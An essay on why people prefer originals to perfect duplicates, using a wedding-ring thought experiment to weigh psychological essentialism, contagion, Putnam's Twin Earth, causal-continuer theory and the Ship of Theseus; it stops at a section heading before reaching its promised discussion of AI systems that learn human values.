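# Why people value originals over perfect duplicates, and what this implies for AI systems that learn human values

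## Originals, perfect duplicates and essences

People often want the original of a thing they care about and turn down a copy, even one they could not tell from the original. Psychologists have studied this preference in children with favourite blankets and in adults who buy art or celebrities' clothes, and philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense. The preference also matters to people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn what humans value, since a system that acts on it must correctly identify what the preference is for.

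If a machine built an atom-for-atom copy of a wedding ring, down to the engraving and the scratch inside the band, the owner would presumably still want the ring she wore at her wedding. (Psychologists have offered children a similar choice, with a pretend copying machine.) It is harder to say why she would prefer the original, since both rings fit and would fetch the same price as scrap gold. She might answer that her husband put that one on her finger, or she might have no answer ready and want it anyway.

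The ring from the wedding is the original. The second ring is a perfect duplicate, meaning that it matches the original in every present physical property but has a different history. No existing machine can make such a duplicate, but the case is useful because it rules out the everyday reasons for distrusting copies, such as poor workmanship or cheap metal.

### Two kinds of sameness

The two rings are qualitatively identical, which means they are exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because they are two things rather than one. The philosopher Derek Parfit explains the difference with billiard balls in *The unimportance of identity*. Two white balls can be exactly alike without being the same ball. If somebody paints one of them red, it is no longer exactly like its earlier self, but it is still the same ball.

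Likeness also comes in degrees, whereas numerical identity holds only between a thing and itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* gives the example of two poodles, which are more alike than a poodle and a Great Dane. Likeness alone can't explain why the owner wants her original ring. Over thirty years of marriage, it has lost a little gold to wear and picked up the scratch, so the machine's copy is more like today's original than today's original is like the ring on her wedding day. If she cared only about likeness to the present ring, she could take either. If she wanted the closest match to the ring as it was at the wedding, a polished copy would be better than both.

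A principle called Leibniz's Law connects the two kinds of sameness. If x and y are one thing, then whatever is true of x is true of y. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005), where F ranges over properties:

∀x∀y[x = y → ∀F(Fx → Fy)]

The law implies that if something is true of one object and false of another, they are two different objects. The original ring was at the wedding and the duplicate, made this morning, was not, so they are two rings, however alike they look.

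The same encyclopedia entry roughly defines a property as extrinsic if a thing can have it only when something other than the thing and its parts exists. Being married to Sally is extrinsic because it requires Sally. Roundness is intrinsic because a thing could be round even if nothing else existed. The rings have the same weight, shape and chemical make-up, but only one has been on a certain bride's finger, which is an extrinsic property because it requires a bride. A perfect duplicate therefore differs from its original only in its history and its relations to other things.

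Philosophers dispute the converse of Leibniz's Law, which says that things alike in every respect must be one thing. Max Black imagined a universe containing only two indistinguishable spheres. They would match even in their relations, yet it seems they would still be two. A ring and its duplicate are not alike in every respect, because they always have different pasts. The ring's owner could therefore want that particular ring or any ring with its past, and the ring case alone doesn't show which.

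### Essences as people imagine them

One well-known explanation of such choices is that people think the original has some deep nature that the copy lacks. This explanation draws on psychological essentialism, which the developmental psychologist Susan Gelman defines in *Childhood Essentialism* as the intuitive belief that certain categories, such as "lion" or "gold", have an underlying reality beyond surface appearances. Psychological essentialism describes what people believe, and the belief may be false. Gelman regards it as a bias, and one of her examples is the belief that the Indian caste system is natural and unchangeable. The belief is wrong even for animals, since the members of a species do not all share one identical inner property.

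The word "essence" has several meanings. In *Psychological essentialism in children*, Gelman distinguishes an essence that is simply a definition (a grandmother is the mother of a parent) from a causal essence, which produces a thing's typical features, as tiger DNA produces stripes. Psychologists usually mean the causal kind. Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony gave the standard account in 1989. In *Why essences are essential in the psychology of concepts*, Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (2001) restate it as the claim that people act as if concepts had essential properties that determine what belongs to the category and cause its surface features.

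People act as if things have essences, but most could not say what those essences are. Medin and Ortony called the notion a placeholder, since a child can be sure that something makes a tiger a tiger without knowing what it is. Researchers disagree about how empty the placeholder is. Michael Strevens proposed that people believe only that something about being a tiger causes stripes, and that psychologists need not credit them with a belief in essences. Ahn and colleagues reply that even young children have views about what sort of thing the cause could be. When four-year-olds were told about a seed that came out of an apple and went into a flowerpot among flowers, they typically predicted an apple tree, although nobody had called it an apple seed. The reply seems fair, but it credits children with little more than a hunch that the cause is biological. Because people cannot identify the essence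 when asked, researchers have to infer the belief from how people classify things and what they predict, which Gelman compares to finding a planet by its pull on a nearby star.

All these essences belong to kinds. The philosopher M. J. Cain (2012), in *Essentialism, Externalism and Human Nature*, distinguishes them from the essences of individuals. A kind essence makes something a tiger, or gold, while an individual essence makes it the particular thing it is. The distinction matters for the ring because the duplicate is just as much gold as the original, so a person who believed only in the essence of gold would have no grounds for refusing the duplicate.

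If an essence explains why the owner chooses her original ring over a duplicate, it has to be the essence of that individual ring rather than of wedding rings in general. Cain asks why a particular history should not be part of a category's essence, and a duplicate of a Picasso is arguably not a Picasso. By the same reasoning, the duplicate ring might not count as a wedding ring. But a stranger's wedding ring does count as one, and the owner would not accept that either.

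People seem to look past appearances when they think about individuals. In *Normative judgments and individual essence*, De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues describe a study in which three- and four-year-olds met a red character called Mr. Red and then learned that it had become green. Most said it was still Mr. Red. In another study, adults read about an accountant named Jim. Of those who read that he had plastic surgery to look like an actress named Marsha, 15 per cent thought his identity had changed, compared with 45 per cent of those who read that he had received Marsha's brain. These experiments test which changes people think an individual can survive, whereas the ring's owner has to choose between two rings that haven't changed.

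Bertamini and Blakemore (2019), in *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly*, suggest that people may see a famous painting as having a true nature that a copy lacks. They mention the philosopher Jesse Prinz's idea that if the *Mona Lisa* burned, people might rather see the ashes than a copy. The ashes would look nothing like the painting, but they would retain some of its matter and its history. Prinz's idea is a conjecture, but it shows how people could stay attached to an object even after it had lost its appearance.

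It is unclear whether one habit of mind explains both people's beliefs about kinds and their attachment to individuals. Gelman's 2004 review opened with collectors who pay more for an original painting than for an exact copy, and offered essentialism as a framework for understanding them. Gelman and Echelbarger (2019), in *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion*, called children's essentialism about categories and their attention to an object's history "related but distinct". The later wording is safer, because evidence that people believe tigers have an essence doesn't show that they believe a particular ring has one.

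### Twin Earth

Philosophers of language also discuss things that seem exactly alike but are not the same, in their work on reference, the relation between a word or thought and the thing in the world that it is about. Many earlier philosophers assumed that what a speaker has in mind determines what her words refer to. Hilary Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, split this assumption into two claims. The first is that knowing a word's meaning is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and the second is that the meaning determines which things the word applies to. He used a story to argue that the two claims cannot both be true.

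Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. Its people even speak English, but its lakes and seas contain a different liquid from H2O, with a long chemical formula that he shortens to XYZ. In the longer version of the argument, *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975), he adds that XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst as water does. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" meant the same thing on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ, which in Putnam's view is not water.

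He then moves the story back to 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry. Oscar, on Earth, has a counterpart on Twin Earth who is exactly like him in appearance, feelings and thoughts, including his beliefs about what they both call "water". Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O, and his counterpart's refers to XYZ. Since their minds are alike, something outside their minds must help determine what their words refer to.

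Putnam argues that the word "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750 because of how people explain such words. A speaker points to a glass and says "this is water", meaning that the word applies to this liquid and to anything that is the same liquid. Whether another sample is the same liquid is a scientific question that may take a long time to answer. An Earth speaker of 1750 who called XYZ "water" would therefore have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. If the glass turns out to hold gin, the speaker never meant the definition to stand, and some fallback applies instead.

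Other people also help determine what a word refers to. Putnam says he cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" applies only to elms, because he relies on people who can. The same is true of "gold", and Putnam mentions wedding rings in discussing it. Most people want their gold ring to really be gold and not just look it, though few could test it themselves.

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word or thought refers to depends partly on the surroundings and history of the person who has it. Cain shows how the argument extends from words to thoughts. Oscar's belief that water is wet is true if and only if H2O is wet, while the truth of his counterpart's belief depends on whether XYZ is wet. Cain also stresses that the hidden structure counts only because speakers intend it to, a point that retellings often leave out. A community could have a word for any clear, drinkable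 liquid, and that word would cover both H2O and XYZ.

That intention looks a lot like a placeholder, a connection Rakoczy and Cacchione (2017) make explicitly. In their account, people who use words like "tiger" and "gold" assume an underlying essence and leave it to zoologists, or to future research, to find out what it is.

Not everyone accepts the verdict on XYZ without conditions. Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, found that ordinary people apply two criteria, one superficial and one deeper. Putnam himself became more relaxed about translation, writing in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982) that he would render the Twin Earth word as "water", and that whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. Jacob McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, argues that an externalist who gives up real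 essences can no longer support Putnam's intuition about the case. The main point survives the first two doubts fairly well, since it needs only that some words work as Putnam describes. McDowell's objection is more serious because it ties the argument to the view that there are real essences.

### From water to wedding rings

The duplicate ring is like XYZ, which a thirsty person could not tell from water but which, on Putnam's account, is not water. The duplicate is not the owner's ring, even though it passes every test a jeweller would apply.

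The two hidden differences are of different types, though. "Water" names a kind, so any glass of H2O will do for Oscar, whereas the owner wants one particular ring. XYZ also differs from water in its inner structure, so a chemist could identify it from a sample. The duplicate ring has the same structure as the original, so telling them apart would take a witness or a record of what came out of the machine.

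Externalism can cover individuals as well as kinds. Putnam points out that when he and his double on Twin Earth each think "I have a headache", they are thinking about different people. Now suppose that each man has a wedding ring, and that the rings match atom for atom. If each thinks "I want my ring back", they want different rings. The wishes differ because of each man's history, not because of anything in their heads or in the metal.

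So a thought can be about one ring and not its double, but that alone doesn't give the owner a reason to care which ring comes back. A visitor to Twin Earth can agree that there is no water in the glass and still drink the liquid happily, because it quenches thirst just as well. The owner could likewise agree that the duplicate is not her ring and wear it without regret. People in 1750 who supposed that water had a hidden nature were right, and chemists later found it. But if the owner supposes that her ring has something hidden in it besides its atoms, there may be nothing to fill that placeholder.

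### Cause and justification

It is easy to confuse the question of what causes the owner's choice with the question of whether her preference deserves respect. Experiments can help identify the beliefs, memories or feelings that lead her to choose one ring over the other. They can't establish on their own whether her preference deserves respect or is a mistake she should give up. She might believe something false about what is in the gold and still have a good reason to want the ring her husband gave her. She might also have no false beliefs but care about something that isn't worth caring about.

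## The view that people value a hidden essence

Some psychologists think that the ring's owner supposes her ring has something hidden in it, and that this explains her choice. Responding in Boston Review to an essay by the psychologist Paul Bloom, the developmental psychologist Bruce Hood writes that people prefer originals because they intuitively take an object to have an underlying property that makes it the thing it is. He notes that one polystyrene cup is as good as another, but the last one Elvis Presley drank from is irreplaceable. In her own response, Gelman agrees with Bloom that people look beyond the surface of objects and that doing so adds to their pleasure in them.

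### How the explanation works

The explanation starts from the essence placeholder in Medin and Ortony's *Psychological essentialism* (1989). According to Kelemen and Carey (2007), adults use the supposed essence of a kind like tigers, gold or stars to explain why its members exist and how they affect other things, as well as how they look.

Appearance alone doesn't reveal a thing's hidden nature, so people look to where it came from. In one task Gelman describes, children hear about a newborn rabbit that grows up among monkeys and never sees another rabbit. By four or five, children tend to think it will still want carrots rather than a banana. For a ring or a cup, people look to who made it and who has handled it.

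Copying can't reproduce those facts. If they fixed the hidden nature, even a perfect duplicate has the original's surface without its nature.

The explanation works only if the owner both believes her ring has a nature the duplicate lacks and values the ring for that nature.

### From kinds to individuals

Medin and Ortony's theory was about kinds, but the ring's owner cares about one particular object. Gelman and Echelbarger distinguish the two cases. Every member of a natural category is supposed to share an inborn essence, whereas an object acquires its own history over time. They argue that essence and history are still alike in some ways. Both are hard to see, since a reproduction can look just like the original painting. Both last, since an object that once belonged to a hated person keeps a taint that is hard to remove. People also treat both as causes, for example when believers expect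 contact with a sacred object to heal them.

Gelman had already used this likeness in 2013 to extend essentialism to individual artifacts, such as the *Mona Lisa* or a tattered childhood blanket. She argued that people's concepts of such objects include the objects' history, and that people sometimes think this history affects the object much as an animal's essence affects the animal. She concluded that essentialism may be a general way of thinking about the world rather than an offshoot of intuitive biology.

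The claim about causes matters most. Past events are permanent and usually invisible, so people can care about an object's history without believing in essences. Their view requires something like an essence only if they think the past left something in the object that still has effects.

Young children seem to think of each object as having its own past. In a study that Gelman and Echelbarger describe, four- and five-year-olds drew a picture while a Winnie-the-Pooh doll was in the room. When the researchers then brought in a second doll with the same name and appearance, the children said that this one did not know what they had drawn. The children were keeping track of individual dolls, but they could do that without believing that either doll had an essence.

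In *An Essentialist Account of Authenticity*, Newman (2016) proposes that people judge an object to be authentic to the extent that it embodies or reflects an essence they value. On this account, the essence can come from something other than the object, so Elvis's cup would embody something of Elvis, and a moon rock something of the Moon. People would then reason about authentic objects partly as they reason about tigers, by assuming that things with the same essence share other properties. Newman found that people do infer that two different-looking paintings by the same artist share an unfamiliar quality, which was given a made-up name.

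This also makes the idea of an essence much broader than tiger DNA. Newman and Knobe (2019), in *The essence of essentialism*, note that researchers have found similar intuitions about concepts such as "scientist" and "Christian". Newman (2019), in *The Psychology of Authenticity*, later divided authenticity into three kinds: historical, categorical and values authenticity. The duplicate ring would presumably have categorical authenticity, since it is a genuine gold ring, but lack historical authenticity.

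Newman's account seems to fit collectors better than it fits the ring's owner. A fan who wants something that belonged to Elvis might be as happy with his comb as with his cup, and might think one of them has more of Elvis in it. But the owner wants her own ring, not just anything her husband handled, and numerical identity doesn't come in degrees. The essence could explain her choice only if it were so specific that just one object could have it, and then it's hard to see what it adds to the fact that this is her ring.

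### Whether artifacts can have essences

Artifacts are an awkward case for essentialism. Gelman and Echelbarger accept that people do not essentialise artifact categories. Cups and tables have no biology, no hidden insides and no sharp boundaries, and learning that something is a cup reveals little else about it.

One response is that an artifact's essence lies in what its maker intended. Xu and Rhemtulla (2005), in *In Defense of Psychological Essentialism*, draw on how adults and children understand artifacts to defend the theory. Children call paint on a canvas a painting if someone put it there on purpose, but not if someone spilled it, even when the two images are identical. The maker's intention might therefore make something a painting, as birth makes an animal a rabbit. However, intention determines only what kind of thing an object is. Someone who copies a wedding ring with a duplicating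 machine intends to make a wedding ring and succeeds, but the owner of the original still refuses the copy.

Gelman's proposal avoids this problem because it concerns individual artifacts and doesn't require cups in general to have an essence. It also suggests a test. If the essence belongs to a particular object and its material, it should remain when the material is made into a different kind of object, so someone who recoils from Hitler's sweater should also recoil from a scarf knitted from the same wool.

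### Contagion

Contagion is the belief that a person's qualities pass into an object through contact and stay there. An object with no inner nature of its own might acquire one this way. Psychologists took the idea from the anthropologists Edward Tylor, James Frazer and Marcel Mauss, who described the "laws of sympathetic magic" in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The anthropologists wrote about traditional societies but thought the laws were universal.

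According to the law of similarity, like causes like, or appearance equals reality, so burning an image of an enemy should hurt the enemy. According to the law of contagion, things once in contact are always in contact, because an essence may pass permanently from one to the other. For example, fingernail parings supposedly contain the essence of the person they came from, and food the essence of the cook (Rozin and Nemeroff, 2002, *Sympathetic Magical Thinking*).

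Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff (1986), in *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains*, found that Americans' behaviour fitted both the law of contagion and the law of similarity. In line with contagion, students did not want to drink juice after a dead, sterilised cockroach had been in it. In line with similarity, most preferred fudge in an ordinary shape to fudge shaped like dog faeces. Students also watched sugar go into two bottles and chose which to label as sugar and which as cyanide. Many were then reluctant to drink from the bottle labelled cyanide.

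The law of similarity implies that a copy should share whatever the original has, because it looks the same, while the law of contagion implies that it should have none of it, because it never touched the right person. Carol Nemeroff and Paul Rozin's chapter in *Imagining the Impossible*, edited by Rosengren, Johnson and Harris (2000), notes that the laws are in a sense opposites. An essence theorist should therefore expect people to place some value on a good copy, and must assume that contagion outweighs similarity whenever people reject a copy. Neither law specifies how strong its effect should be.

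According to Nemeroff and Rozin, people think an essence passes through physical contact, either direct or through another object. They believe almost any quality can pass this way, including an illness, a skill or moral worth. A brief touch can be enough, and any part of a person carries their whole essence, so Hitler's fingernails would be as evil as his heart. The effect also fades slowly. When people rated a sweater that someone with AIDS had worn, the effect was 92 per cent as large a year after the wearing as it was one day after.

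The supposed influence can also pass from an object back to the person it came from. About 30 per cent of students felt some discomfort at the thought of an unsavoury or disliked person having their hairbrush or a lock of their hair. On this view, the ring's owner might worry about who gets the original if she takes the duplicate.

Fedotova and Rozin (2018), in *Contamination, association, or social communication*, call the essence in contagion "strikingly similar" to the one in Medin and Ortony's theory. But the likeness is only partial. A tiger is supposed to have its essence from the start and to be a tiger because of it, whereas Hitler's essence would enter a sweater after it was made, without changing what kind of thing it is.

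Nemeroff and Rozin interviewed 36 people to find out what they imagine this essence to be. Participants rated how they would feel about wearing a sweater that had touched, for example, a lover, an enemy, someone with hepatitis or dog faeces. They then rated it after different kinds of purification, such as sterilising it or having Mother Teresa wear it. When the contact involved illness or disgust, most people's answers suggested a physical residue that washing removes. When it involved a lover or an enemy, washing had much less effect and contact with someone of the opposite character worked best, which suggested something non-physical. About a third of the participants instead applied one model, physical or spiritual, to everything.

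If the essence were a physical residue such as sweat or skin, an atom-for-atom copy would contain it too, and the owner would have no reason to turn the copy down. The essence would therefore have to be non-physical to explain why people reject a perfect duplicate, though a residue could explain why they reject ordinary replicas.

It is also unclear how far people believe any of this. Participants often admitted that their reaction to the cockroach juice was irrational but still refused to drink it. In another study, people imagined brief contact with a lover, an enemy or a stranger, who each had the flu. They expected the enemy's germs to make them sickest and the lover's least sick, but rated their chances of catching the flu about the same in each case. Nemeroff and Rozin therefore count vague "as if" feelings as magical thinking, alongside openly stated beliefs. The ring's owner might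 feel that something of her husband is in the ring but deny believing it if asked.

### What the view predicts

If people value an essence that arrived through contact, removing the traces of contact should lower an object's value. Hood says collectors do not want their celebrity keepsakes washed, and Gelman and Echelbarger cite an experiment in which sterilising celebrity memorabilia reduced its value. But this prediction fits a physical residue better than the non-physical essence that Nemeroff and Rozin found in beliefs about people, including loved ones. If essence theorists can explain a loss of value by a residue and no loss by a spirit, washing tests very little unless they establish beforehand which of the two a person believes in.

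Value should also rise with closeness of contact, so a sweater Elvis wore should be worth more than one he only owned. If a brief touch is enough, most of the increase should come from the first contact rather than further wear. This prediction helps distinguish contagion from association, in which an object matters because it brings a person to mind. Hood compares holding a biography of Hitler that details his atrocities with holding a cookbook Hitler used. The biography is the stronger reminder of his crimes, but Hood suspects most people would find the cookbook more offensive to hold.

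Fedotova and Rozin asked 131 American adults about a similar pair, a new copy of *Mein Kampf* and an English dictionary that Hitler had owned and used. Although 69 per cent thought *Mein Kampf* was the stronger reminder of him, 47 per cent would rather hold it and 43 per cent would rather hold the dictionary. So Hood's "most people" was too strong, but association alone does not easily explain why so many preferred to hold the stronger reminder.

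Contact with a disliked owner should make an object less desirable. If people wanted celebrities' belongings only because they were rare or famous, a notorious murderer's clothes would be desirable too. Some people do collect such things, but Fedotova and Rozin mention that the Canadian Armed Forces, which usually recycle equipment, burned a convicted serial killer's uniform. In her response to Bloom, Gelman objects that his examples all involve positive contagion and leave out the bigotry and cruelty that can come from the same thinking. In India, for instance, caste rules about sharing food rest partly on avoiding the essences of lower castes.

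Negative contagion is also much more common than positive contagion. Nemeroff and Rozin report that nearly all their participants showed negative effects for objects such as sweaters and hairbrushes, while only about a third showed positive ones, even when they could choose the admired person. This is a problem for the essence view as an explanation of why people treasure originals. If most people feel no benefit from contact with someone they love or admire, contagion can't be the main reason most of them would want to keep a wedding ring.

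Finally, the preference for originals should appear in children before they understand prices. Adults might want originals because they sell for more or impress other people, but a three-year-old is unlikely to have these reasons. Gelman and Echelbarger report that three-year-olds prefer their own worn toys to new ones of the same type.

Three-year-olds also keep track of which object is theirs. In *Tracking the Actions and Possessions of Agents*, Gelman, Noles and Stilwell (2014) showed them sets of three objects that were identical or differed only in colour. The experimenter pointed out one object, saying either "This is yours" or "This is a sarn", then moved the objects around while the child watched. Children told that an object was theirs picked it out on an average of 4.5 of six trials, compared with 2.8 for children told only a name. Guessing would have given two. The result makes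 it unlikely that people learn to care about particular objects only from markets and museums. It fits the essence view, but children who simply wanted to keep what was theirs would produce the same result.

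## Explanations that need no hidden essence

The owner of the wedding ring may refuse the duplicate without believing that the gold has a hidden essence. She could be keeping track of which ring is hers and caring about its history. Or she could be responding to prices, memories and what other people expect of her. Neither explanation requires a belief in an essence, so if one explains her choice as well as that belief does, it does so with fewer assumptions.

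### Keeping track of the right ring

The owner who wants her own ring back needs a way to decide which ring is hers, and she can't tell it from a perfect duplicate by looking. In 2006 the psychologists Lance Rips, Sergey Blok and George Newman proposed that people answer such questions by tracing causes, an idea they called the causal continuer theory. Newman later put forward the essentialist account of authenticity.

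Rips explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Straat Science* that a later object counts as the same individual as an earlier one if it is a close enough causal outgrowth of the earlier object and closer than any competing outgrowth. A woman at a thirtieth school reunion may look nothing like the girl in the class photograph, but she is the same person, and not an impostor, if she grew out of that girl. The strips of a shredded magazine also grow causally out of it, but probably not closely enough to count as the magazine.

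Let C(x, y) stand for how closely a later object y grows out of an earlier object x, and let θ be the lowest closeness that will do. People then judge y to be the same individual as x if

C(x, y) ≥ θ, and C(x, y) > C(x, z) for every other later object z.

The theory adapts an idea of the philosopher Robert Nozick. Oddly, its second condition means that whether an object counts as the original can depend on what else exists. An object that would count if it were the only candidate fails if there is a closer one.

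The duplicating machine has to read the original ring to copy it, so the duplicate also descends causally from the wedding ring. But the original's connection to that ring is much closer, because it is still the same lump of gold. The owner therefore counts the original as hers without needing to think about an essence.

If the machine destroyed the original while copying it, the duplicate would have no closer rival and might count as her ring. *Divisions of the Physical World* (Rips and Hespos, 2015) describes a similar experiment by Rips, Blok and Newman. Participants read about a machine that copied the particles of a lion named Fred, destroying the old ones, and assembled the copies in the same structure somewhere else. On more than 90 per cent of trials, they judged that the result was still Fred. The figure fell below half when the machine had copied some of the particles from a different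 lion or a tiger. None of Fred's own matter survived in either version, so participants can't have identified him by his matter. They seem to have cared whether the whole animal derived from Fred.

This result counts against the view that people believe in an individual essence that no machine can copy, because such an essence should have been destroyed along with Fred's particles. However, participants only said which animal was Fred, and nobody asked whether they would be content to have him back in that form.

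De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, tested the competition between original and copy more directly by asking people to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of them. When the original stayed alive, 15 per cent identified with the copy alone, compared with 24 per cent when the scientists killed the original. In a later experiment, the scientists killed the original and then revived it, and the share who identified with the copy alone fell from 32 per cent after the death to 16 per cent after the revival. These shifts are in the direction the theory predicts. But even when the original was dead, most people did not identify with the copy alone, perhaps because they demand a closer connection for themselves than for a lion.

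### The Ship of Theseus

The second condition matters most when two objects each have a good claim to be the original. Plutarch wrote that the Athenians preserved the ship of the hero Theseus by replacing its old timbers, and that philosophers disagreed about whether it remained the same ship. Thomas Hobbes added a man who keeps the old planks and reassembles them in the same order. That leaves two ships, and they can't both be the one Theseus sailed.

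On the causal continuer theory, both ships derive closely enough from the original to be candidates for being the same ship. The reassembled ship has the original planks but spent years as a pile of timber, while the repaired ship has none of those planks but has been a working ship throughout. Which is closer to the original depends on how much weight a person gives to matter and how much to an unbroken working life. Suppose, for simplicity, that each ship scores 1 on its strong point and 0 on the other, and that matter has weight w and working life has weight 1 − w. The reassembled ship then has closeness w and the repaired ship has closeness 1 − w, so the reassembled ship is closer if w is more than a half, and the repaired ship is closer if w is less. Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, suggests that the two dimensions arguably weigh the same for a ship. In that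 case the ships tie, and neither counts as the original under the theory.

Until the collector finishes rebuilding a ship from the discarded planks, the repaired ship has no rival and easily counts as the original. If people then decided it wasn't the original, their judgment would depend on what someone did with the planks, even though the repaired ship hadn't changed. Many people find that hard to accept as an account of what identity is, but it could still accurately describe how they judge it.

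People seem to differ in how they weigh an object's continuity against its original material. In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues gave people in 22 countries a modern version of the puzzle. Over thirty years, John has replaced every plank of his rowboat, Drifter, and he has just built a second boat from the old planks. Of the 2,426 participants who passed a comprehension question, 64 per cent said that the repaired boat was Drifter. The figure was 82 per cent in Italy and 50 per cent in Mongolia. In Colombia, where the participants belonged to the indigenous Nasa people, 71 per cent chose the boat with the original planks. Participants who could express their certainty as a percentage averaged about 79 per cent, whichever boat they chose.

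The type of object also matters. Rips and Hespos report simpler versions of the puzzle in which seven-year-olds and adults judged the object with the new parts to be the original when it was a starfish-like creature, but chose the one with the old parts when it was a star-shaped paperweight. This makes sense, because an animal constantly renews its tissue but can't survive being taken apart.

Why someone wants the object may matter too. In *Two Ships of Theseus*, Dranseika told about a hundred people that John's friends wanted to borrow Drifter for an outing, and 66 per cent of them picked the repaired boat when they had to choose. When the friends wanted it for an exhibition in a maritime museum, another hundred people split evenly. The samples are small, but someone who wants a relic might well care more about the planks than someone who wants to go rowing. Tobia, Rose and Schaffer (2017),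 in *Folk teleology drives persistence judgments*, conclude from four studies that people's views about what a thing is for directly cause their judgments about whether it has survived. If so, people are tracking purpose as well as causal history.

The causal continuer theory doesn't set the weights in advance, so it can accommodate almost any of these splits after the fact, which is a weakness. It has more trouble when people say that both objects are the original, because it allows at most one. When Dranseika let people favour both boats, between 44 and 71 per cent did so, and it was the most common answer in all five of his studies. De Freitas and Rips mention another study in which as many as half the participants said that both pieces of a split iceberg were the original. However, one of Dranseika's options read "there is a sense in which Suzy is right", and people who chose it may have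 been noticing two meanings of "the same boat" rather than believing that one boat had become two. Essentialism also has trouble with people choosing both, because an essence that makes something this very boat ought to be in only one boat.

### Why the history should matter

People can keep track of a thing without being fond of it. Someone who rents a car has to find the right one in the car park, but would accept another of the same model. The historical explanation therefore needs a second claim, that people value some objects for their history. A woman might want the ring from her wedding simply because it was at her wedding. With works of art, the history that matters might be the artist's performance in making them.

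Rips and Hespos cite a study in which four- and five-year-olds thought a flag pin that had belonged to the US President deserved a place in a museum more than an identical pin that had not. The children may have imagined that something of the President remained in the pin, but they could have given the same answer just by knowing whose pin it was and thinking that museums are for things like that.

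Materials have histories too. Rips and Hespos found the retailer Sears selling cufflinks made of seat wood from Tiger Stadium for $149.99, and an eBay seller asking $2,800 for a piece of wood supposedly from Noah's Ark. The cufflinks were never a stadium seat, but the wood in them was once part of one. In the same way, a person who recoils from a scarf knitted out of Hitler's sweater may be thinking only of where the wool has been. Turning an object's material into something else thus fails to separate the belief in an essence from a concern with history, though it would count against anyone who thought that people cared only about whole objects. (Rips and Hespos knew of no experiments on whether people value substances for their past.)

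A better way to separate the two explanations is to ask what people expect the object to do. People who think Einstein's pen holds something of Einstein might hope to write better physics with it, while those who care only about its history can treasure it and still expect it to write like any other pen.

### What the research on kinds requires

The essentialist explanation of the ring draws support from research on how people think about tigers and gold. The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed that people's belief in causes can explain the findings of this research, without any belief in essences. For example, a child who hears about a rabbit growing up among monkeys predicts that it will want carrots. An essentialist would say that the child believes in a rabbit essence that causes a taste for carrots. Strevens points out that the prediction requires only the causal part of this belief.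 The child need only know that the animal is a rabbit and think that something about being a rabbit, whatever it is, causes a taste for carrots.

Strevens called beliefs of this form K-laws, short for kind laws. As Ahn and colleagues describe his view, K-laws can explain several things that psychologists had used essences to explain. One is how people distinguish lasting features from passing ones. Something about being a tiger causes stripes, but nothing about being a tiger makes it hungry at this moment. Another is why children who hear that a circus trainer has dressed lions in tiger costumes still call them lions. On Strevens's account, they do so because they know that the stripes didn't come about in the natural way.

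Ahn and colleagues object that Strevens never says which causal beliefs count as K-laws. For example, hunters wiped out the dodos because dodos were slow, naive and tasty, so something about being a dodo led to their deaths. Yet "dodos are killed by hunters" hardly seems to be a law about dodos in the way that "tigers have stripes" is a law about tigers. Ahn and colleagues think people rule it out because they expect the relevant causes to be biological.

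They also argue that people expect a single cause behind all of a kind's features, whereas K-laws would allow one cause for a tiger's stripes and an unrelated one for its fierceness. In an experiment they cite, participants learned categories that had no defining feature, but almost all said afterwards that there must have been one.

The second objection is stronger because it identifies a belief that Strevens's account does not predict, but it still leaves the two sides fairly close. Ahn and colleagues would count someone as believing in an essence if she thinks something about an animal's biology makes it what it is, even if she has no view about where that something is or whether it defines the kind. Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007), in *Metamorphosis*, relate Strevens's view to another alternative, causal homeostasis, in which a system of linked properties replaces the single essence.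 They found that relatively few people classified in the strict essentialist way.

Strevens's account can't by itself explain the owner's choice, because K-laws describe features that membership in a kind causes, and the duplicate ring has every feature the original has. His argument does weaken the analogy between tigers and the ring. If the research on tigers doesn't show that people believe in tiger essences, it gives even less reason to think they believe in an essence of one particular ring.

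### Price, memory, ownership and display

A second group of explanations leaves aside how people identify objects and looks at what they get out of having the original.

The simplest explanation is price. A collector offered a painting or a copy of it should take the painting, even if he dislikes it, because he can sell it for more. Price explains many real choices, but not the ring, since a jeweller would pay the same for the original or the duplicate. This explanation also assumes that other buyers prefer originals, without explaining why they do.

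Memory works by association. The owner has seen the ring alongside her husband for thirty years, so seeing it brings him to mind, along with some of what she feels about him. A duplicate would do this equally well if she thought it was the original. If she knew it was a duplicate, it might make her think of the machine. This explanation predicts that other strong reminders, such as a wedding video, should be precious too, and that the ring should mean less to her if she forgot the wedding. It less easily explains why people want relics of events they never witnessed, although they may have learned the association from books.

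People tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to acquire it, which economists call the "endowment effect." Handing over the ring may feel like a loss, and receiving a duplicate may not fully make up for it. But this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Suppose the owner learned that someone had secretly switched the rings ten years ago. If only ownership mattered, she would be reluctant to switch back, because she has come to think of the duplicate as hers. Most owners, though, would surely want the first ring returned.

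People may prefer originals for display, because of what owning one shows other people. The owner of Elvis's cup can tell her guests its story, and a spouse who wears the ring from the wedding shows loyalty. A duplicate would impress people equally well if they didn't know it was one, but its owner would have to lie about it or risk exposure. If display explains the preference, it should be weaker when nobody else will ever see the object or hear about it.

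These mechanisms can operate together, which makes them hard to refute as a group. If people still prefer an original when nobody can sell it, a defender of these explanations can appeal to memory, and if those people have no memories of the object, to the wish to display it. For a test to be fair, researchers have to name one mechanism beforehand.

### Authenticity as a shared fiction

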